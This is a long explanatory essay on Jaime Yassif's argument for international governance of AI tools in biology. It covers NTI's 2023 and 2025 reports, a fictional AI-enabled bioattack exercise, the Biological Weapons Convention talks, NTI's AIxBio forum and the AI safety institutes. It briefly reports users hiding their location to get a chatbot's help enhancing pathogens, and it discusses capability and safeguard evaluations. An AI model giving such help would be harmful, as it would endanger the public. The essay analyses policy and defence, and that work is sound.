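# Jaime Yassif's case for international governance of AI and biology

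## Who is Jaime Yassif, and why does she want AI in biology governed across borders?

Jaime Yassif specialises in biosecurity, the prevention of disease outbreaks that people cause by accident or on purpose. Until the end of 2025 she led the biological programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington. There she began studying what NTI calls AIxBio capabilities (earlier, "AI-bio"), AI tools that help people engineer living systems. Scientists use these tools to design vaccines, drugs and industrial enzymes. Yassif and her co-authors argue that someone could also use them to make a biological weapon, and that countries should build safeguards together because a pandemic that starts in one country will reach the rest.

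Yassif came to the governance of AI in biology through weapons policy as much as through science, and much of her career was international well before it involved AI. Her NTI profile, *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, lists a doctorate in biophysics from Berkeley and a master's degree in science and security from King's College London. At the US Department of Defense, she worked on East Asian security and on oversight of the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which helps other countries secure or destroy weapons of mass destruction. Later, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, she recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants, some of which started new work in China and India.

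Yassif told the British magazine Prospect that she had known since the early 2000s that synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms, would be consequential. The next pandemic, she said, "could be as bad, or it could be orders of magnitude worse" than Covid. When a member of Congress asked her at a House hearing whether the United States was prepared for another pandemic, she answered "No." Shortly before the Prospect interview, she had briefed delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, in Geneva on what AI might change.

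After stepping down as vice president, she consulted for NTI, which now lists her as former staff affiliated with Technology Governance Solutions, LLC. The newest paper on her NTI page is a survey of AIxBio trends for the winter of 2025–2026. According to its summary, the next 18 months will probably determine whether companies' voluntary safety practices and international coordination can keep pace with the technology. The rest of her public case comes from work from 2025 and earlier, most of it written with colleagues.

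### The tools, and what stands in a misuser's way

Most of that work builds on an account of the danger published in October 2023. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), which has five authors including Yassif, draws on structured interviews with more than 30 experts and a virtual workshop. The authors did not seek consensus among the experts, so the paper reports what "many experts" or "a few" believe, without giving probabilities. The recommendations are the authors' own. The paper ends by calling for an international body, but everyone on its published list of participants worked for an institution in the United States or Europe.

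Carter and colleagues sorted the tools into three kinds. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, gather published information and explain it in plain words. A malicious person who knew little biology could use one to learn about dangerous agents and what resources the work would take. The experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought a chatbot added very little to an ordinary search engine, and in 2023 chatbots gave made-up answers that a novice would struggle to spot.

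Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules and systems. They were harder to use than chatbots, and their users were mostly specialists. The worry was that such a tool might design a toxin, or one day a pathogen, more harmful than anything in nature. Many of the experts also pointed to a nearer problem with DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA often check who their customers are and what they order. The checks compared orders with known dangerous sequences, but AI can design unfamiliar proteins that do the same harm.

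Few of the interviewees worried about automated science, in which AI plans experiments, runs laboratory robots or interprets the results. Those who did thought it might help a larger weapons programme, such as a government's, or generate data that would make design tools more capable.

Sandbrink (2023) plots the number of people able to cause harm against the amount of harm they could cause, in a diagram that Carter and colleagues adapted. Language models mainly increase the number of people, because they lower barriers for those without training, while design tools increase the amount of harm, because they extend what experts can do. The risk grows if the two kinds of tool merge, and several interviewees expected chatbots to learn to operate design tools for users.

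This is an example of dual use, the term for knowledge or equipment that can be used for good or harm. In design tools, the two uses overlap unusually closely. Carter and colleagues pointed out that a tool that can minimise a molecule's harmful effects in the human body can equally well maximise them. A Google DeepMind researcher made the same point about vaccines in 2026, telling the Financial Times that the information an AI uses to make one can also "create a bioweapon" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). A safeguard therefore can't simply remove the dangerous ability and leave the useful one.

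Yet Carter and colleagues noted that a malicious person with a design would still lack the money, laboratory space, materials and tacit knowledge to turn it into a weapon. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Many designs also fail. Experts in protein design considered a tool successful if 20 to 50 percent of its designs met their criteria, and all the designs must be tested to find the ones that do. Designing whole pathogens is harder still. Scientists had the genome of the Covid virus early in the pandemic but could not predict from it how the virus would spread.

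Two years later, Yassif and three co-authors published a second report, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025). It describes how 14 senior figures responded to a fictional AI-enabled attack at a tabletop exercise in Munich. The participants agreed that the scientific barriers were dropping, but some insisted that physical access to reagents and equipment remained an obstacle that AI would do little to remove. Several described the scenario as the kind that security professionals take seriously despite its "assumed low probability".

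### The argument for acting internationally

The case for governing these tools across borders is scattered through the two reports and NTI's own papers. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The tools spread across borders.
2. An outbreak would too.
3. Rules in one country leave gaps elsewhere.
4. Competition between countries and between companies weakens safety.
5. So countries need shared safeguards.

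Carter, Yassif and their colleagues wrote of the "rapid development and proliferation" of AI-bio capabilities. Yassif had made a related point alone in The Economist, writing that "the barriers to entry for engineering biology are falling", a passage quoted in NTI's *Jaime Yassif on “The Need for Better Safeguarding of Bioscience”*. The appendix to the 2023 report lists 19 design tools and marks 15 as open source, which means that anyone can download, run and alter them. Academics build many of these tools, often with modest computers, and their colleagues expect them to share. Only two of the eight general-purpose language models in the appendix were open, and the most advanced came mainly from companies in the United States and Britain, with some development in China. In 2023, then, the claim of rapid proliferation was strong for design tools but much weaker for the best chatbots.

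Both signed reports more or less assume that an outbreak would cross borders, which seems obvious after Covid. NTI's unsigned paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) makes the point explicitly. It argues that every country has a stake in safeguards, whatever its level of AI development, because the consequences of misuse "will almost certainly extend beyond state boundaries". One participant in NTI's discussions observed that "the risks will come for free", whereas a country needs years of investment before it benefits from AI.

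The claim holds for contagious diseases but not for toxins, which poison only the people exposed to them. In 2023 the most mature design tools were for single proteins, and the experts thought the most feasible way to misuse them was to design new toxins, the harm least likely to spread. The argument for international governance relies on the more distant possibility of AI-designed pathogens, and its strength depends heavily on how distant that possibility is.

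The step about gaps is a reconstruction that connects two points in the texts. Carter and colleagues noted that no country yet required DNA makers to screen their orders, and NTI complained that work on guardrails (measures that make an AI tool harder to misuse) was fragmented and confined to a handful of mostly Western organisations. The inferred link is that someone blocked by one country's rules can use a tool that another country leaves unregulated. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, lends this some support by observing that many laboratories abroad have not committed to the standards that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for themselves, and that open models are largely free of any enforceable commitment. But a gap is only as dangerous as the unregulated tools it leaves available. If the unregulated model is a year behind the regulated one, strict rules at home still usefully delay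 access to a dangerous capability by about a year.

The concern about competition is the part of the argument least attributable to Yassif. The warning that a pursuit of AI superiority could become a "race to the bottom on safety and security" comes from the foreword to the 2025 report, which was signed by Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive, and the retired ambassador Wolfgang Ischinger, but not by her. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, a post with no named author, repeats it. The worry is plausible. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center shows the same pressure. It discusses the risk of catastrophic misuse alongside the risk that heavy regulation slows American innovation, and recommends that policymakers fix the vulnerabilities without giving up technological dominance. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to regulate its own companies while foreign rivals remain unregulated.

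Competition does not always push in that direction. DNA synthesis companies compete, yet they set up voluntary screening standards together. The Munich participants thought self-interest gave these companies good reason to do so, since a firm whose product ended up in a weapon would face lawsuits and a ruined reputation. Whether AI developers have the same incentive probably depends on whether anyone could trace an attack back to their model.

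Yassif clearly supports international governance. Both reports recommend an international forum to develop and spread good practice. She also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* alongside scientists and policy specialists from institutions in China, India and Nigeria, a far wider group than was consulted for the 2023 report. She and her co-signatories ask for something looser than a treaty with inspectors. Experts would agree on the standard internationally, and each state would implement it at home. According to NTI's summary, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, the statement asks governments to promote the safeguards through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.

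### How much could a few countries do alone?

The biggest question Yassif's argument leaves open is how much international governance would add to national rules. If a few countries host most of the leading developers, rules in those countries might prevent much of the misuse. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests from anywhere in the world, and its home government can require it to do so without any other government's agreement.

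Some recent American proposals start with their own country in this way. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) present their plan as a way to secure the United States and promote innovation. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also addresses the United States first, though it calls for the federal government to work with industry and international partners on model safeguards and DNA screening.

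Control at the source also has limits. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, recounts that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid which country they were in while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The episode can be read as support for national governance, since a single company under one country's laws noticed the attempts. It can also be read as support for Yassif's case, because the users were trying to defeat any rule that depends on location.

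NTI answers the concentration argument by predicting that the concentration won't last. It wrote in 2024 that AI development sits in a handful of states for now, but "this will not always be the case". Even if that is right, national rules could still help in the meantime. The appendix to the 2023 report provides a better answer. Development of the large language models is concentrated, but university groups were already giving design tools away, and no American or British law can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. I think national rules can therefore do most for chatbots, while shared norms among scientists, funders and journals matter most for design tools.

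### How the 2023 estimate has aged

Carter and colleagues were writing in the year of GPT-4, and their findings about language models have dated fastest. Their interviewees found chatbots useful to beginners but imprecise on hard technical questions. The idea that these systems mainly help novices no longer fits the evidence. By October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) could cite tests, in *Biosecurity Strategy*, in which AI models outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. According to *From cyber-security to biosecurity* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model solved a third of the hardest data-analysis tasks that biology experts had put together, including some that no human who took the test could solve.

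Expert opinion changed along with the scores, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes. In December 2024 researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere reviewed the literature and concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were approaching the level at which they could substantially raise the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. A month later Anthropic published trials in which people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well on tasks relevant to acquiring a biological weapon, and the company applied a stricter tier of protections. Yoshua Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, to which 100 experts contributed. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that report, describes the year between the report's 2025 and 2026 editions as a "fundamental shift".

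Design tools have also advanced since 2023, when the authors could not say if or when AI would produce reliable designs for anything as complex as a pathogen. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have now used AI to produce novel viruses. A new virus may not be able to infect people, let alone start a pandemic. Still, this work provides evidence that the case for international governance had lacked, because viruses, unlike toxins, can spread between countries.

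The doubters' case is weaker than it was, but part of it still holds. Their best remaining argument is that a test score is a poor guide to what someone can do in a laboratory. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between scores and real-world risk an open question, even though the leading AI companies cite SecureBio's tests when they release new models. Answering troubleshooting questions well is evidence that a model has some of the tacit knowledge that the 2023 report counted as a barrier. It doesn't show that a beginner following the model's advice would succeed, and the beginner would still need materials and equipment.

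History also partly supports the doubters. The Munich participants recalled that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda both tried to develop biological weapons, and that such groups failed mainly because they lacked the expertise or because the authorities caught them first. AI may supply the expertise, but it doesn't obviously help a group evade the police.

Others object more to the attention the danger gets than to the estimate of it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) urges at least as much focus on how AI can expand the solutions as on the danger. One Munich participant went further and suggested that AI might help attackers most among small groups and defenders most among states, since governments can use it for outbreak detection and vaccines. That is more reassuring for countries with laboratories and a functioning health service than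 for countries without them.

Acting on a guess also has drawbacks. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes how the US National Academies, in a consensus report, rejected blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks and preferred rules that take effect once a specified capability appears. Raj Panjabi is more alarmed but reaches a similar conclusion. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi calls voluntary safeguards insufficient and asks for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Both approaches need somebody to define the trigger and watch for it, and a trigger written into one country's rules would not bind a developer in another.

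## Can the Biological Weapons Convention and other existing bodies do the job?

A rule meant to bind developers in every country needs a legal basis, and the obvious candidate is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The treaty took effect in March 1975 and was the first to outlaw an entire class of weapons. By November 2026 it covered 189 countries (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). In published work, Yassif treats the BWC as worth strengthening but looks elsewhere for the governance of AI tools. The reasons are what the treaty bans, whom it binds and how slowly its members change it.

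### What the treaty bans, and whom it binds

According to *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Patrick and Barton (2024), the Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful purpose, or the equipment to deliver them. Because the ban depends on purpose, the same virus can be lawful in a vaccine programme and unlawful in a weapons programme. The ban also covers weapons designed with AI. But a scientist who builds a protein-design model for drug discovery and posts it online has not made a weapon, and the ban doesn't require that scientist to check who downloads the model.

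The treaty also binds governments, not companies. It reaches a private developer only through the laws of the developer's own country.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, comes somewhat closer. It prohibits transferring weapons of mass destruction and related technologies to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, and governments must implement it through their own laws. Whether an AI model counts as a related technology will probably depend on how each government writes its controls. The Australia Group is a voluntary arrangement in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export rules for materials and technology useful in biological weapons.

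The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with disease, whatever its cause. In 2022 it published guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences, which is not binding on developers. It has a stronger role with smallpox. A committee that the WHO has hosted since 1999 oversees research on the live virus and inspects the two sites that hold it, one in Russia and one in the United States. Inspection is manageable when there are two known sites and both governments consent, but freely shared design tools meet neither condition.

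None of these bodies places a direct duty on people who build AI tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to start narrow, and in September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council to back agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). For members of the BWC, such a ban would mostly forbid what the treaty already forbids. It would add more if it specified what governments must require of developers, or gave somebody the power to check compliance. A few weeks before Amodei's request, Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, had dismissed calls for an international agreement of this kind as "disconnected from reality".

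### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have large inspectorates. Patrick and Barton put the budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency at $387 million, with about 2,500 staff, and that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at $83.5 million, with 500. The BWC had a budget of $2.1 million in 2023 and a secretariat with four permanent staff, who have no power to monitor what members do.

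Biology explains part of the difference. A nuclear weapons programme needs extensive plants and rare materials, and a chemical one needs huge volumes of chemicals, many of them with no legitimate use. Microbes reproduce, so a biological programme needs only a small quantity, and its equipment is often the same as a vaccine laboratory's. Patrick and Barton imagine inspectors finding scientists at a high-security laboratory in Belarus engineering a deadly tick-borne virus. The lead scientist says the team wants to make a vaccine, and the inspectors cannot easily prove otherwise. AI probably makes inspection harder, because a design on a computer leaves less physical evidence than a culture in a freezer.

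The convention's limits are partly political. In 1994 governments began to negotiate an additional agreement with mandatory declarations, routine visits and short-notice investigations. The George W. Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would hamper legitimate research, expose commercial secrets and undermine American sovereignty without deterring determined cheats.

In place of verification, members fill in voluntary questionnaires, known as confidence-building measures, about their relevant activities. Participation is low, and the forms miss much of what private companies do. A country that suspects another of cheating has to look outside the treaty for help. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but as of 2024 had used that power only for alleged chemical attacks.

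Observers disagree about how much the lack of inspectors has hurt the treaty. The US government believes that Russia and North Korea run secret offensive programmes in violation of it. But Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on BWC meetings, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

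### The Munich exercise

Yassif's most direct evidence that existing bodies fall short comes from the tabletop exercise that NTI ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In such an exercise, participants talk through a fictional crisis while the organisers reveal it in stages. Severance and colleagues describe three of them:

- **July 2026.** An unusual virus appears in several cities of an invented country, Ankovia, at the same time. It has caused almost 55,000 cases and 821 deaths across 13 countries, and it shows signs of genetic engineering.
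- **August 2026.** Cases pass 360,000. Investigators trace the virus to KILL-9, an extremist group with trained virologists. The group had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy its supplies and had used AI design tools to engineer the virus.
- **August 2027.** The world has recorded more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. The participants now act as an international commission of inquiry and discuss how to prevent a repeat.

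The 14 participants agreed that existing security arrangements were inadequate. They thought the BWC and the WHO lacked the technical expertise to deal with AI-enabled threats and could not adapt fast enough, and they broadly agreed that the BWC and Resolution 1540 were ill-suited to tools that change so quickly. But they had little interest in entirely new formal regimes. Some of their ideas, such as monitoring financial transactions and life-science supply chains for signs of a weapons project, relied on existing authorities.

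They also wanted an official international forum to analyse threats and discuss red lines, meaning levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention. Governments could use it to agree on common red lines. The participants' wishes conflict a little, because they preferred improving existing bodies to creating new ones but worried about overburdening bodies that lacked the expertise.

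The report states that its authors' recommendations don't necessarily reflect the participants' views. Yassif and her co-authors recommend a "global platform", with NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum as an example. This is looser than an official forum, which suggests formal participation by governments. None of their four recommendations is to change the BWC. The bluntest criticism of the treaty, that institutions like it are "not agile enough", appears in the foreword, which Yassif did not sign.

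An exercise like this can show where experienced people think institutions would fail. The participants came from public health, counter-terrorism, biotechnology and diplomacy, so their agreement on the gaps deserves some weight. But the group was not independent of NTI, since it included Joan Rohlfing, NTI's former president, and Elizabeth Cameron, who had written up an earlier NTI exercise with Yassif. Two participants worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. Nobody on the list came from a leading AI developer, the WHO or the BWC's secretariat, so the people whose competence was in question had no chance to respond.

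The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is. The organisers wrote a story in which the attack succeeds, then asked the participants to recommend ways to stop the next one, so it is unsurprising that none of them favoured waiting to see what happens. The death toll comes from an epidemiological model whose inputs draw on outbreaks of a related virus and on Covid. The model estimates how far a virus with the chosen properties might spread once it is circulating worldwide. It doesn't estimate the chance that a group like KILL-9 could make one.

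### The role Yassif leaves to the treaty

Five years earlier, Yassif had helped to run a Munich exercise with a different culprit. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, by Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, describes the scenario, in which a fictional government conducts illegal weapons research until an accidental release kills more than 50 million people. The BWC exists to prevent this kind of programme, but the report found that countries lacked robust ways to make clear what their bioscience research was for, and that the world lacked the capacity to quickly investigate outbreaks of unknown origin.

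NTI has proposals for both. Patrick and Barton, who credit them to the organisation and name no individuals, list four steps on transparency:

- Countries would assess their own bioscience capabilities in more detail.
- They would involve people outside government in that work.
- The BWC's secretariat would get more resources to analyse what countries submit.
- Countries would volunteer to have their peers review them.

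NTI proposes a Joint Assessment Mechanism in the office of the UN Secretary-General to assess outbreaks of unknown origin. It would fill the gap between the WHO, which is strongest on natural outbreaks, and the Secretary-General's existing power to investigate alleged attacks. Yassif signed the 2020 report that identified this gap, but the proposal is best credited to NTI.

The same caution applies to *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, which NTI lists on Yassif's profile without naming its authors there. Its summary urges BWC members to take concrete steps on transparency and to build confidence that countries comply with "the norm against biological weapons development".

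This approach makes sense if inspectors often can't tell a weapons project from a vaccine project. Regular, detailed reporting may at least reduce false suspicions, and it gives other countries something to question. The 2025 exercise also supports the approach, because participants saw no feasible way to stop a government from using AI in a weapons programme except by influencing its intentions. A strong norm can do that, while a state that can build its own chatbot can avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. However, voluntary openness reveals most about honest countries. A government with a secret programme can submit a false report and show peer reviewers only what it chooses.

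### The case for strengthening the treaty first

Patrick and Barton name two immediate priorities. The first is to strengthen the BWC with a larger staff and budget, stronger monitoring and verification, and penalties for countries that break the rules. The second includes safeguards on AI, DNA synthesis screening and laboratory standards, so they don't think the treaty is enough by itself.

Patrick and Barton's most important argument is that AI may make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The taboo on these weapons has held partly because armies saw little use for them. When Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", since a pathogen can infect the side that releases it. Patrick and Barton warn that AI may help governments design more precise weapons, aimed at particular groups or even individuals.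 Such weapons remain speculative, but if they became feasible, governments would be more tempted to cheat on a treaty that nobody verifies. Even before then, the United States and China might each start a programme out of fear that the other had one, and good practice among AI developers would not calm that fear.

The 2025 report suggests Yassif's side would reply that AI tools change faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. Even a BWC with inspectors would check governments and their laboratories, and KILL-9 was neither. Safeguards on the tools could also begin without waiting for the BWC, which has had no verification for half a century.

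Patrick and Barton concede part of this. They think a new agency modelled on the nuclear one would be a "heavy diplomatic lift", and they suggest that willing countries move ahead in smaller groups while staying in the BWC. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that began with the G7 countries and whose standards became a global norm in practice. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether scarce diplomatic effort should go first to the treaty, to address secret state programmes, or to the tools, to address small groups.

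### Where the negotiations stand

The argument for the treaty also depends on whether its members can agree to strengthen it. They have been trying since 2022, when they set up a working group open to all members. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the result.

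By the end of the ninth session of talks, in August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because countries may abandon what they have accepted if the whole report fails, and the remaining text includes some of the oldest disputes. For example, importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological materials and technology, while exporting countries insist on their right to refuse. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States also questioned language about "legally-binding" verification.

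The members are not close to creating a verification system. The draft would set up another open-ended working group to discuss one. A UN transcript records a compromise on the group's agenda, which would cover prohibited activities, agents and toxins, and equipment and means of delivery. The negotiator who introduced the text had kept it general so as not to prescribe what the experts should discuss. They could presumably take up AI tools, but those headings do not require them to.

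Delegates made more progress on scientific advice. They agreed that a new review group would report to members every year, and that temporary groups could study particular topics. The experts would serve as individuals, not as government representatives. These groups would partly answer the complaint in Munich that the BWC lacks expertise, and an annual report is far more useful for AI than one every five years. However, they would only advise governments and would not set rules for developers. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), Yassif's former colleagues David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix warn that new mechanisms will matter only if members supply the resources, expertise and political support to use them.

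The working group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design new viruses. He wanted the next review conference, in 2027, to put parts of the agreement into effect at once, because a slower process might delay them until the following conference in 2032.

The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). In the same address, he noted that the treaty still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

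Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether to take the work to another forum. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks. Even if the delegates reach an agreement, the 2027 review conference must still adopt their report, so the BWC will have no scientific body of its own to study AI before then.

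## What would the new forum, the AI safety institutes and the AI summits each do?

Yassif and her co-authors propose that an international forum develop and spread good practice for safeguards, and that national institutes test AI models and check whether companies' safeguards work. Governments would provide money, incentives and rules. The international AI summits held since 2023 would provide political commitment, though this role is mostly implied. Severance and colleagues base their proposal for institutes on a pledge that leaders made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and Yassif co-chaired a meeting at the next summit, in Paris.

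Each body's role roughly depends on its powers. At the Munich exercise, some participants thought that punishing misuse might work only at the national level, where governments can enforce the law. Many also saw funding as a national tool, since governments can make biosecurity a condition of research grants. A forum would have neither courts nor grants, so it would have to rely on persuasion.

Carter and colleagues also suggested that governments make rules faster, write policies jointly with outside AI experts, and give explicit powers to non-governmental bodies that develop safeguards. They expected some of these experiments to fail and recommended giving new bodies an expiry date.

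### How the forum began

NTI released the 2023 report in London, alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its first recommendation was an international "AI-Bio Forum", where AI developers and biosecurity experts would meet regularly to share safeguards and identify new risks. In NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, Yassif welcomed the biosecurity items on the summit's agenda and said that afterwards "we will need to roll up our sleeves and get to work".

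NTI then set up the forum. It held a planning meeting in January 2024 and the forum's first meeting, online, in April. More than 25 people took part, including representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In June, experts meeting in Cambridge, England, discussed how the forum should operate, using a paper NTI had drafted.

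In its July 2024 white paper, NTI compared seven existing organisations as possible models. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets technical standards for air travel, but setting a standard takes two years on average. The World Economic Forum is good at bringing business and political leaders together, but it does not set standards or develop tools. IBBIS, which NTI incubated to work on DNA synthesis screening, develops tools, but its reach may be limited without official ties to the UN.

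NTI recommended that the forum start as an independent non-profit, like the World Economic Forum and IBBIS. It could then stay independent or join a UN agency, another standard-setting body, or an existing AI initiative such as the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and non-profits. NTI thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new UN body in the current political climate, so it suggested gathering support from a growing "coalition of the willing".

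### What the forum has done

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* reports more than 25 members and names the 19 who chose to be listed. They include staff of Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience, the research organisation RAND, Tianjin University and the Indian Institute of Science. NTI says the forum includes policymakers, but nobody on the public list gives a ministry or an AI safety institute as their affiliation.

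Much of the detailed work happens in smaller groups. In autumn 2024 NTI convened one on safeguards for biological design tools and another on new capabilities, risk assessment and testing. More than 50 experts took part, Teran writes for NTI. One project aims to standardise the metadata that design tools record about how someone used them. A company that receives an order for synthetic DNA could then look at how the customer arrived at the design, as well as at the sequence.

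In July 2025 the forum published NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*. It had more than 35 signatories at its launch and now has 43, including Yassif, Yoshua Bengio and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark. The signatories warn that AI could help someone design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature, possibly "within the next few years". Only one of them, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, lists a leading AI company as an affiliation. The listed affiliations do not imply that employers agree.

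The statement's signatories call on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to work together on guardrails and governance, but they do not name a treaty, an institute or a deadline. NTI alone made the more specific recommendations published alongside the statement, which include regulations and financial incentives. The signatures are therefore good evidence that experts in many countries share the statement's concern, but weak evidence that they support any particular form of governance.

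The forum's newest project began in 2026, after Yassif had stepped down, and the announcement doesn't mention her. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, formed a group of people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test AI models for dangerous biological abilities. These testers can get different results from the same model. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) explains that even setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that testers don't always report the setting. A government comparing two models might then mistake a difference in how they were tested for a difference in their abilities.

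The group separates three kinds of study that people often confuse:

- A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs certain tasks. A low score helps to rule out a dangerous ability only if the test could have detected it and the testers got the best performance they could from the model.
- A safeguard evaluation measures whether controls, such as refusals, stop harmful help under stated conditions. A model that passes may still have the dangerous ability underneath.
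- An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Its result may not apply to people with different skills or equipment.

None of these directly measures the risk of an attack. To estimate that risk, analysts also need to specify the attacker and the method of attack, and to show that the AI removes an obstacle or makes the harm worse.

The group plans to publish a shared reporting template and a research agenda. It won't certify models or audit companies. Participation is by invitation, NTI doesn't publish the names, and participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American testers to take part. They also exclude unpublished results, which may include the most worrying ones.

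It is hard to find a government or company that has changed its practice because of the forum. The activities NTI lists for the forum are meetings, papers and statements. The clearest signs of influence concern the 2023 report, which predates the forum. According to Carter's summary for NTI, the report informed the British summit's discussion paper, which cited it. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) also lists it as a reference. These citations show that people involved in policy read the report, but not that they acted on it.

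NTI estimates that fewer than 3 percent of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse, which suggests that good practice has not spread far. The figure may overstate the problem, because many of the other models may be too harmless to need safeguards. Companies may also have made changes that they did not announce or credit to the forum.

### What the institutes would do, and what they do now

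Severance, Yassif and their co-authors recommend that every government with AI investments or a domestic AI industry create an institute for AI safety and security, with biological safeguards as part of its mission. Each institute would coordinate research on guardrails, using experts inside and outside government. It would also test the guardrails that companies propose, using intelligence about real threats. Companies would get an independent check of their safety measures, and governments might need fewer restrictive regulations if voluntary measures proved good enough.

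The 2025 report describes this as building on commitments made by ten nations and the European Union at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The pledge is weaker than the report suggests. Leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions", so a country could meet the pledge without founding an institute. The pledge also does not mention biology.

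The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. At its first meeting, delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They also jointly tested a model in several languages.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

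The members' names have also diverged. Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes, while Britain has an AI Security Institute and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, which wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for rigorous measurement.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises independent testers on choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and getting a model's best performance. Testers can apply this to questions about biology, but the guidance is for language models, and the open-source design tools that university groups release need different tests.

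Biology is also hard for institutes to cooperate on. At Seoul, ministers planned to share test datasets "as appropriate". Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive data on biological and other weapons. That is sensible, because a list of good questions about making a pathogen could help somebody make one. But it means an institute without its own biologists can't simply borrow another country's test, which is a good reason for institutes to have their own biosecurity expertise, as Yassif asks. In the United States, NIST is rebuilding some of the country's capacity to share methods by restarting a task group on chemical and biological security that includes outside organisations.

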